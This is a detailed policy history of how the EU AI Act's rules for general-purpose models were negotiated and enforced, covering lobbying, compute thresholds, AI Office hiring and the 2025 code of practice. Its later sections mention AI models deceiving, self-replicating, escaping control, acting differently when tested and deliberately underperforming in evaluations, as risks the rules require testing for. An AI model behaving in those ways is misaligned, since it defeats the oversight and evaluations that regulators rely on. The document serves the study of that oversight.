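On 2 and 3 October the Commission suggested dividing the rules into two tiers to spare smaller developers. All foundation models would follow good practice in areas such as documentation and testing, and the most capable would face further duties, possibly including outside audits. The idea could have come from several sources. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) noted that it resembled Open Future's own July proposal. Kutterer compares the result to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives the largest platforms extra duties. Commission officials were already enforcing that law, so they may have thought of tiers themselves.

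By mid-October the negotiators were discussing a top tier of "very capable foundation models", which independent auditors would regularly check. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier.

The large companies asked for different things. Microsoft told governments on 13 October, four days before the tiered plan became public, that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. Google (2023) called thresholds based on computing power unsuitable and wanted a code of practice, written with industry, for the most advanced models. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' four-column format, with its preferred wording in the last column.

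After a trilogue meeting on 24 October, a deal on tiers looked likely, according to Tech Policy Press. On 7 November Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed that the Commission enforce the rules and be able to demand access to models (Akin Gump, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, 2023).

### The French-German-Italian paper

Three days later the deal collapsed. France and Germany wanted the planned rules for foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that as he left the room he would have put the whole Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

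On the weekend of 18 and 19 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Agence Europe reported that developers would publish information about each model, including its intended uses and the results of bias studies. They would face no penalties at first, but the EU might introduce some later for repeated violations, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. The three governments rejected the two-tier plan and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the models.

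The Commission had defended the same principle in 2021, and applying it would again have left the Ghent firm with most of the duties. The paper's central phrase was also nearly a contradiction. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions.

The Commission quickly gave way, and on 19 November it proposed keeping two tiers but adding only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Two officials told TIME that negotiations would probably centre on this version. If they had been right, the AI Act would have contained no binding safety duties specific to the most powerful models.

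### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two start-ups strongly influenced the French and German positions. Mistral AI, founded in Paris in the spring of 2023, had 22 employees. Its adviser and part-owner Cédric O had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As a minister he had said "we need more regulation" of AI, but in October 2023 he warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), but he sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

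In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August and argued for regulating uses of AI but "foundational technology not at all". The economy minister, Robert Habeck, appeared at the company's press conference announcing $500 million in funding. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said.

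Habeck's worry was reasonable, since a large company can absorb legal costs that would ruin a small one. But the two-tier plan already addressed most of it, because neither start-up had a model anywhere near the top tier. Both presumably objected because they hoped to build one. Mensch also told TIME that regulating applications was the only way to prevent American companies from capturing the regulator.

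Aleph Alpha also explained at German and EU hearings how large language models work. Governments with few specialists of their own need outside help to understand this, and Aleph Alpha, a domestic company with a model to sell, was eager to provide it. Officials in that position find it hard to separate the technical explanation from the lobbying.

### The experts' letters

The paper provoked quick replies. On 26 November the ethics forum AI4People published an open letter warning Macron, Scholz and Meloni that companies regulating themselves "may prioritise their profits over public safety and ethical concerns" (Davies, 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*). Two days later AI experts wrote to the German government that an AI Act that did not cover foundation models would be "a historic failure".

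The supporters of binding rules had little else in common. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, listed them on 1 December. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who worried that AI could cause human extinction, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who in 2019 had reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group if its guidelines discussed such worries. FLI was on the list alongside the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and organisations of European artists and writers.

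The campaign group ControlAI published a YouGov poll on 29 November in which more than two-thirds of respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain supported regulating foundation models. The poll is only weak evidence of what voters wanted, because ControlAI had commissioned it and few respondents would have known the details of the dispute. But the result made it harder for the French, German and Italian governments to say that the public was on their side.

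### The December agreement

The last trilogue began at three in the afternoon on 6 December. According to Agence Europe, the negotiators had settled the rules for general-purpose models by one o'clock the next day. They finished the rest of the Act late on 8 December. A text from the first day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), contains most of what became law.

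Every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it trained and tested the model;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the Commission and protect their models and the models' physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Models that anyone can download and modify under an open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, which suited Mistral, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

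| Text | Every general-purpose model | The most capable models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Identify and reduce risks, with independent experts | The same | Binding |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Publish information about the model and its tests | The same | No penalties at first |
| Agreement, December 2023 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Binding |

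The three governments' codes survived, but now as codes of practice that a provider can follow to show that it complies. A provider that doesn't follow one must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. The independent auditors proposed in October were gone, so developers could evaluate their own models. For people worried about extreme risk, this was probably the most serious loss, because a company under pressure to release a model has a reason not to look too hard for problems.

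The field had more success with the explanatory part of the text, which guides regulators on what systemic risk includes. It lists help with biological and chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed five weeks earlier, in November. Because European governments had already endorsed that wording, they could hardly dismiss loss of control as science fiction when it was written into EU law.

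Kutterer finds the definition of systemic risk circular. The risk has to be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the text defines as capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. But most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. A developer could therefore argue that bias, for instance, is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects.

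### How the threshold works

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, while it processes text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. So, roughly:

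operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below it. The smaller model would reach the threshold if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

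The choice of threshold greatly affected how many models the rules would cover. Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The lowest would have covered models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power they settled on, 10^25. In early 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought that only GPT-4 was above the final threshold.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold misses more of the intended models over time. Stanford CRFM preferred to measure a model's impact, for example by counting its paying customers or the applications built on it. That makes more sense for bias, which does more harm the more people use a model, than for biological weapons, where one user may be enough. Developers can also calculate the number of operations before training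 ends, but they can't count customers until the model is on sale. The text requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It could, for example, designate a 70-billion-parameter model that performed as well as much bigger ones. In deciding, it may consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results, types of input and output, and number of users. A model is presumed to have a large reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

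Conversely, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. Both decisions require officials who can judge a model's abilities from technical evidence, some of it from a company with a stake in the outcome. Stanford CRFM had urged the EU to give the future AI Office enough technical expertise for this, but the office did not yet exist in December 2023.

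### Why the duties survived

Parliament's negotiators probably deserve the most credit. They had written binding duties into their position, they left the November meeting when two governments tried to remove them, and no AI Act could pass without Parliament's agreement. Palaskas, whose preliminary findings draw on a survey and interviews, also credits Parliament with getting new general-purpose AI provisions into the law. Despite their size, the three governments could not block the law on their own, because blocking a law in the Council takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. Everyone also faced a deadline, because the European elections were due in June 2024 and no side wanted to be blamed for the failure of such a prominent law.

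ChatGPT made Parliament's position possible. Before its release, governments had been willing to postpone the details. A year later, members of Parliament could point to a product that many of their voters used. But the same excitement about AI helped Mistral and Aleph Alpha raise money and convinced ministers that Europe needed its own leading AI companies. ChatGPT's release therefore made the rules matter more to both sides, but it doesn't explain which side won.

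Support from smaller firms helped Parliament answer the claim that regulation would hurt European business. The European Digital SME Alliance, which had 45,000 members according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), wanted rules for foundation models, as it had in 2022. The Mozilla Foundation also argued that such rules would spare smaller firms from fixing faults they had not caused. Once the strictest duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, even small developers had little reason to keep opposing the rules.

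Safety organisations seem to have had more influence on the design of the top tier than on whether binding rules survived. So many other groups wanted binding rules that neither FLI nor The Future Society can take credit for them. The compute threshold is more distinctive of safety organisations. Kutterer traces the idea to GovAI, and the July 2023 paper led by GovAI researchers had suggested 10^26 operations as an example. But President Biden's executive order on AI had used the same figure in October, so European negotiators could have taken the method from Washington, where GovAI's work was also well known.

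### Who softened them

Companies had far more access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings on AI recorded in 2023, up to October:

| Who met outsiders | Meetings on AI | With companies and trade associations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the European Parliament | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 87% |

Only twelve of the Commission meetings were with civil society, and one was with academics or research institutes. According to the group's later count, 78% of the Commission's meetings in the whole of 2023 were with industry.

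These figures show who got meetings, but they predict the outcome badly. Of the 277 meetings with members of Parliament, 225 took place before the June vote, and Parliament voted for binding duties anyway. The count also leaves out meetings with national governments, so it misses the start-ups' most important conversations, which were with ministers in Paris and Berlin.

In *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, Wang (2025) argues that EU legislators resisted Google and Microsoft until June 2023 but gave way after European start-ups joined in. In Wang's account, the start-ups had better access to their own governments, seemed more credible as sources of technical information, and could appeal to the EU's wish for technological independence. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis credited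 "a lot of work" for improvements "on the finish line".

The timing fits Wang's explanation for the November crisis, but that explanation accounts less well for the final text. The Commission had already suggested lighter duties for most models in early October, several weeks before the three governments' paper. French pressure may have contributed to that suggestion too, since O had helped to organise the executives' letter in June. But a tiered system was also an obvious compromise between a Parliament that wanted duties for all foundation models and governments that had agreed only to postponed duties. The start-ups can more plausibly claim credit for the open-licence exemption, the prominence of codes of practice and perhaps the loss of independent audits.

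In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by the American companies had faded towards the end of the negotiations, when Mistral was making much the same case. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, so this doesn't prove it had an arrangement with the American companies. But the partnership weakened the argument that had persuaded the French government, that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American technology.

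## 2024 to 2026: AI safety expertise and government jobs

The AI Act left officials with judgements that require technical knowledge. Suppose a company reports that its new model could not help an amateur make a pathogen. The official reading the report has to ask whether the testers let the model search the web, how many attempts they gave it, and whether they tested the version on sale. An official who doesn't know to ask these questions will probably accept the result.

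### Two separate gaps

People who study AI safety rarely hold policymaking posts in government, and the officials who hold those posts often lack technical knowledge. These two problems need different remedies. A safety researcher who joins the Commission may achieve little without knowing how to get a proposal past its lawyers. An experienced official can learn to interpret the results of a safety test without having done AI research.

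The shortage of specialists in government is the better documented problem. In autumn 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it was "highly unlikely" that any EU institution already employed a highly qualified AI scientist. Both then worked at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and were arguing for outside recruitment. Conrad reported in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that some former fellows of Talos, the field's own training programme, worked at the AI Office. But all 17 of the programme's placements were in think tanks, and placements in EU institutions were still only an idea.

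Most evidence about what officials know is impressionistic. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the Europe 2031 scenario, said he joined the project because of the "incredible translation barrier" between Brussels and San Francisco, according to the Guardian's *A viral doomsday scenario aims to shake Europe out of its AI complacency* (2026). Negele had led research on European frontier AI at RAND, an American think tank. He often visits San Francisco, and said that from there, events in Europe looked like "a slow-moving car crash".

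Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, rejects the scenario's main recommendation but has a similarly low opinion of officials' knowledge. Kaltheuner said in a podcast discussion with Negele (Jahangir, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, 2026) that policymakers "know so little about AI" and don't understand its market well enough. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe disagreed, telling Schaefer that Commission officials may not be engineers but have "a strong understanding of the technology". After speaking to about a dozen people who work on European AI policy, Schaefer concluded that the divide between Brussels and Silicon Valley was real, with some caveats.

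None of them had tested what officials know, and most of them want officials to take their advice. Negele also said on the podcast that he and his co-authors had written papers and briefed policymakers, but "somehow nothing stuck". The officials may not have understood, or they may have understood and disagreed, as Kaltheuner does. If they disagreed, a better translator would not have changed their minds.

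The kind of knowledge officials lack also matters. According to *Europe 2031*, the clearest signals about what comes next in AI come from "a dense network of Silicon Valley elites". Knowing what these people expect is useful, but many of them have a financial stake in those expectations. Checking a company's safety test takes a different skill, which an official can have while doubting that AGI is near.

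### The AI Office from 2024 to 2026

The AI Office faces both gaps because it needs officials who can examine a model and also write a decision that will hold up in court. When the office opened in 2024, the Commission planned for it to have 140 staff. Sixty already worked for the Commission, and it hoped to fill the other 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). In June 2024, four of the office's five units had a head, but the AI safety unit did not. The office also had no lead scientific adviser to oversee its technical judgement of general-purpose models.

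The EU AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in March and July 2024, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. So the office could attract people who knew the subject, at least in small numbers.

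Finding people to lead them took much longer. Applications for the scientific adviser's job closed in December 2024, but both senior posts were still vacant when Transformer published its article. By then the code of practice was finished and the duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply. The Commission eventually chose Matthieu Delescluse as head of AI safety, according to MLex's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

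| Date | AI Office staff | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 60 from the Commission, 80 more planned | No head |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | No head |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 |

The June 2026 figures come from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of Parliament, had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models after the news about Anthropic's Mythos. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". People with cybersecurity backgrounds are well qualified to judge whether a model can break into a network or be stolen. Their training is less relevant to judging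 whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, so Virkkunen's answer doesn't show whether the unit has the right experts.

A Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* gave the lower figure for July, and Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit at 36. These differences are small and matter less than the shortfall across the whole office, which had 145 people seven months after it had hoped to have about 160.

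On 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers took effect, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Tech Policy Press described them more cautiously as posts the Commission had proposed. According to Nair's *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown*, the AI Office was still advertising for about 40 technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff in early September. If these were the same posts, most of the new team had not yet been hired when enforcement began. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described an earlier plan for 53 people, some of whom would have run a scheme for companies to try out AI products under supervision.

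Advocates of strict enforcement want a much larger staff. Axel Voss, a German conservative who worked on the Act, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 the two units had 72 people between them, and would have 110 even if all 38 new people joined them.

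These targets are partly guesswork, since nobody had enforced such a law before. The workload depends mostly on how many companies make the most capable models. The Future Society estimated in 2023 that there would be about ten, so the safety unit would have just under four people for each. Four good engineers could learn a lot about one company's safety practices, but not while also handling an emergency at another.

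### Why the Commission hires slowly

Job advertisements for the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. The Irish member of Parliament Michael McNamara told Transformer that most Europeans in other sectors would consider these good salaries, but that the pay is too low to compete for AI experts. Leading companies often pay these experts more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's fixed pay scales give managers little room to offer more to someone they badly want.

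The contracts may also put people off. The specialist jobs advertised in September 2026 were for contract agents, whom the Commission hires for a limited period. To get a permanent post, they normally have to pass a separate competition. An engineer would be giving up a higher salary for a job that may also be less secure.

Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the delays "concerning", given the deadlines in the law. Open competition makes it harder for officials to hire their friends, but the long process favours people who can wait, and a good machine-learning engineer usually has other offers.

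Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which rules out most British and American specialists. According to Baneth, there are no fixed national quotas, but there is an unspoken political wish for a mix of nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface considered the pool of European AI talent "very small". Many of the best people leave for the United States, and those who stay in Europe tend to prefer London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels.

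Transformer's article is the most detailed public account, but it isn't fully independent of the field. Its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from FLI, as the article disclosed. Tarbell and Talos were also once part of the same organisation, Training for Good. But McNamara has no obvious connection with that network, and the salaries and nationality rule are easy to check.

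### Why AISI hired faster

The British government founded AISI in 2023, and within three months it had recruited staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, according to Petropoulos and Reddel. The AI Office had hired neither of its two senior specialists after more than 100 days. By August 2025, AISI had about 250 employees, about 90 of them in technical roles.

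AISI can't match the companies' salaries either, so pay alone doesn't explain the difference. It was free of much of the usual bureaucracy, could pay more than normal civil service rates, and could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its initial funding of £100 million was more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer, using CFG's figures, gave for the AI Office. At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI during 2025.

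The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. AISI could fill its first posts with researchers because it had no law to enforce, while the AI Office needed lawyers and people to work with 27 governments. The AI Office's total of 145 staff also includes units that promote research and innovation, so it exaggerates how many people supervise AI companies. Uuk, however, found it hard to understand why the AI Office was "much less ambitious" than AISI when it had a law to enforce.

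Critics had complained about the influence of effective altruism in Britain because the government relied on personal contacts. The Commission faced the same complaint, even though its slower procedure should have protected it.

### Fellowships and secondments

The best-known training route into European AI policy is the Talos fellowship, which began as Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship. One early fellow reported that about 300 people had applied for 12 places. Fellows spend eight weeks in an online reading group and a week in Brussels. Talos then pays many of them to work at a think tank or similar organisation for four to six months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*. By late 2025 the programme was taking about 50 people a year.

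The week in Brussels helps fellows make contacts as well as learn. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams describes talks by people from the AI Office, its parent department and FLI, and workshops on the EU policy cycle and on pitching new policies. This is good preparation for people who understand AI but are new to EU policymaking, though it does less for officials who need to learn about AI. Chiara, who worked at Talos, raised the possibility of a separate programme for technical people moving into policy.

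Talos Network reported in a funding appeal that, by its own count, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into jobs contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety. That count includes jobs at think tanks, some of which had hosted fellows, as well as government posts, so it doesn't show how many alumni became officials. Talos also cites a survey of AI safety organisations by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that came out of effective altruism, in which Talos ranked second in the world as a source of AI policy staff. Those organisations may judge candidates differently from ministries.

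The figure also doesn't show what difference the fellowship made. A reader of the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk than whoever would otherwise have got the job. People who win one of 12 places from a pool of 300 applicants might well have found good jobs anyway. Talos could test this by comparing its fellows with the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 60% of those applicants also ended up in AI policy, the programme would deserve little of the credit for its 70%.

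Talos would like to place more fellows in government, but the source of its funding makes this difficult. Most of its money has come from Coefficient Giving, and Talos says some institutions are wary of staff paid by a single American donor or have rules against accepting them. It therefore asked for €200,000 from other sources to fund six-month placements at about €20,000 each.

The institutions have good reason to be wary. Coefficient's main donor invested in Anthropic, so someone paid by the foundation could have ended up helping to write rules for that company. Finding more donors would help only if they had different interests. Another donor, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), recommended a grant of $129,000, according to its *Talos Network* (2026). FLI lobbies the EU and hosts Talos fellows.

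Most fellows are too junior to have filled the AI Office's vacancies for a head of safety or a chief scientist. In 2026 Talos planned a second programme for people with at least ten years' experience, who it thought could go straight into senior jobs. It acknowledged that it had not yet tested whether they would achieve more than younger fellows.

National governments can also lend staff to the Commission. A seconded national expert works in Brussels for a few years while keeping a job and salary at home, usually in a ministry or another public body. This avoids the Commission's pay scales, and the expert brings useful knowledge back. But the government must already employ someone who understands advanced AI and be willing to lose that person temporarily. Small countries may have nobody to send. Think-tank staff can rarely use this route, unlike the one the British government offered them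 in 2023.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a panel of up to 60 independent scientists. The Commission took applications between June and September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

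At least 80% of the scientific panel's members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway or Switzerland, and no country may have more than three. The panel can therefore include some people whom the AI Office can't employ. Ten of the 60 members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* are nationals of countries outside this group. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the American Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, and the British safety researcher Adam Gleave.

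People from the AI safety field are well represented on the EU scientific panel. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped build Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society. Another member, Markus Anderljung, was lead author on GovAI's 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. Five members are current or former researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university's *CFI members appointed to EU scientific panel*.

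But the panel also includes people from outside the AGI policy field. Most members work in universities, and they include the ethicist Judith Simon, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and the roboticist Raja Chatila, who sat on the Commission's expert group in 2018. The Commission's press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), also announced the members of the advisory forum, where the EU's human-rights agency has a permanent role.

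Panel members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They may still work for organisations that lobby on the AI Act if they declare it.

Besides giving advice, the panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model by simple majority, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company, although the AI Office may refuse. By November 2026, members had contributed questions to the office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

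The panel partly fills the first gap by giving leading safety researchers a formal role without requiring them to move to Brussels. It can't fully replace staff, because its members have other jobs, and when they disagree about a model, an official still has to decide who is right.

### Effective altruists in the safety unit

*Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by MLex on 25 March 2026, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi wrote that the movement's focus on catastrophes had "increasing sway" and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. He contrasted it with an AI ethics tradition based on human rights. The full article is for subscribers, and the public opening doesn't give the number of officials or define a link, which could mean anything from years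 on a foundation's payroll to attending one conference.

The claim is plausible because the movement has recommended these jobs. 80,000 Hours's *European Union, AI Office* lists the office among employers that could be promising for "helping AGI go well" and singles out the safety unit's work on large-scale risks. Talos trains candidates with money from the movement's main donor and introduces them to officials. If the unit's current staff then choose colleagues who think as they do, one school of thought could come to dominate the unit without anyone planning it. Its officials might write excellent questions about biological weapons but overlook a model that discriminates against millions of people.

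The more innocent explanation is that the Commission needed people who could test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and few Europeans had studied this. Many of those who had were effective altruists or had worked for groups the movement funded, because for years hardly anyone else would fund such research. Nuclear regulators also hire people who are concerned about accidents. On this view, excluding candidates with links to the movement would have left the unit with even fewer specialists.

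Both explanations could be partly true, since a regulator can hire the best available people and still end up with too narrow a range of opinions. The unit's attention to catastrophes is weak evidence of capture by itself, because negotiators had written biological weapons and loss of control into the AI Act's explanatory text in December 2023, before the unit existed. But the Commission's list of systemic risks, which McNeil quotes, also includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. If the unit rarely asked companies about these, even when it had good evidence of harm, that would suggest capture.

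Recruitment records would be better evidence. If the unit repeatedly passed over equally qualified specialists in discrimination or online manipulation, the shortage of candidates would be a poor excuse. Critics who think the unit is too narrow would do better to encourage such specialists to apply if hardly any had done so. The unit's work before July 2026 would also be useful evidence, because almost any competent regulator would have given more attention to loss of control after that month's incidents.

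Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons. The Commission publishes biographies and declarations of interest for the 60 panel members, who only advise, but not for every official in the unit that handles the cases. It could publish how many of those officials had worked for AI companies, universities, human-rights groups or organisations funded by Coefficient Giving, while still protecting their privacy.

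## 2024 and 2025: writing the code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation must be or how much risk is too much. The code of practice of July 2025 fills in many of these details. Thirteen outside experts wrote it, several of them from organisations that work on extreme AI risk.

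### Why the law needed a code

Ways of testing AI change faster than the EU can pass laws. An evaluation that was thorough for a chatbot in 2023 is of little use to a regulator assessing an agent that can browse the web and run its own code. In EU product law, technical standards normally set out testing methods, but they take years to write. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) therefore described the code as a possible bridge until a standard was ready.

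Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider. Following the code should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

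The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach. The code probably also affects companies that refuse to sign, because an official assessing their methods will want to know whether they are at least as good as the code's.

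### Who wrote the text and who only commented

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs to lead four working groups, looking for expertise, independence from the companies, and a mix of countries and genders. One group covered transparency and copyright, which concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The other three covered systemic risk, and their nine leaders wrote the safety and security chapter.

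Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center in Berlin, and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found the British AI Safety Institute, and Alexander Zacherl, who had worked there, were also vice-chairs. In 2024, people from this field were drafting the rules themselves, whereas in 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had to persuade politicians to adopt its amendments.

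The text had to stay within the Act, the Commission and the national officials on the AI Board had to approve it, and the leading companies had to be willing to sign it. The AI Office also gave the chairs legal advice.

About a thousand people took part in the wider process. They could attend working-group meetings and send written comments, but the chairs decided what to do with the comments. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The first draft drew 354 responses and the second 336.

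Participants had little time to comment on each draft. The first came out on 14 November 2024, with comments due two weeks later. The second followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The third was published on 11 March 2025, and participants had less than three weeks to respond. A large company can assign lawyers to a long document over Christmas more easily than a small think tank can.

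Companies that make general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. According to the European Commission, one round was planned for the week of 20 January 2025, a week before a similar meeting with national governments. The chairs had good reason to consult the companies, which knew the most about how they tested their models, and a voluntary code would have been useless if nobody signed it. But the workshops also let the companies due to be regulated press their objections in a smaller meeting, an opportunity most other participants did not have.

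The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began to apply, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### What a company has to do before releasing a model

The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

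At least two weeks before releasing a new model, each of them must have a written framework that explains how it manages systemic risk. The framework includes forecasts of when the developer's models will become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

The company then identifies the risks its model could pose. Every signatory has to assess these four:

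- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

A signatory must therefore address loss of control even if its managers consider the idea far-fetched. The code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and models that create or improve other AI systems. In 2019, the Commission's expert group had reduced similar concerns to a footnote.

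The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, but it has more freedom to decide which of these are serious enough to pursue. Earlier drafts included large-scale discrimination on the mandatory list, and rights groups objected when the chairs removed it.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must get the best performance they can from the model, at least matching what a real attacker could achieve, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The code suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations.

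The company's report to the AI Office must explain how testers prompted and equipped the model and scored the results. It must also include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which officials then have to interpret.

Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It sets measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, a tier might be the ability to guide an untrained person through a difficult laboratory step. The company has to explain how much risk it will accept at each tier and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

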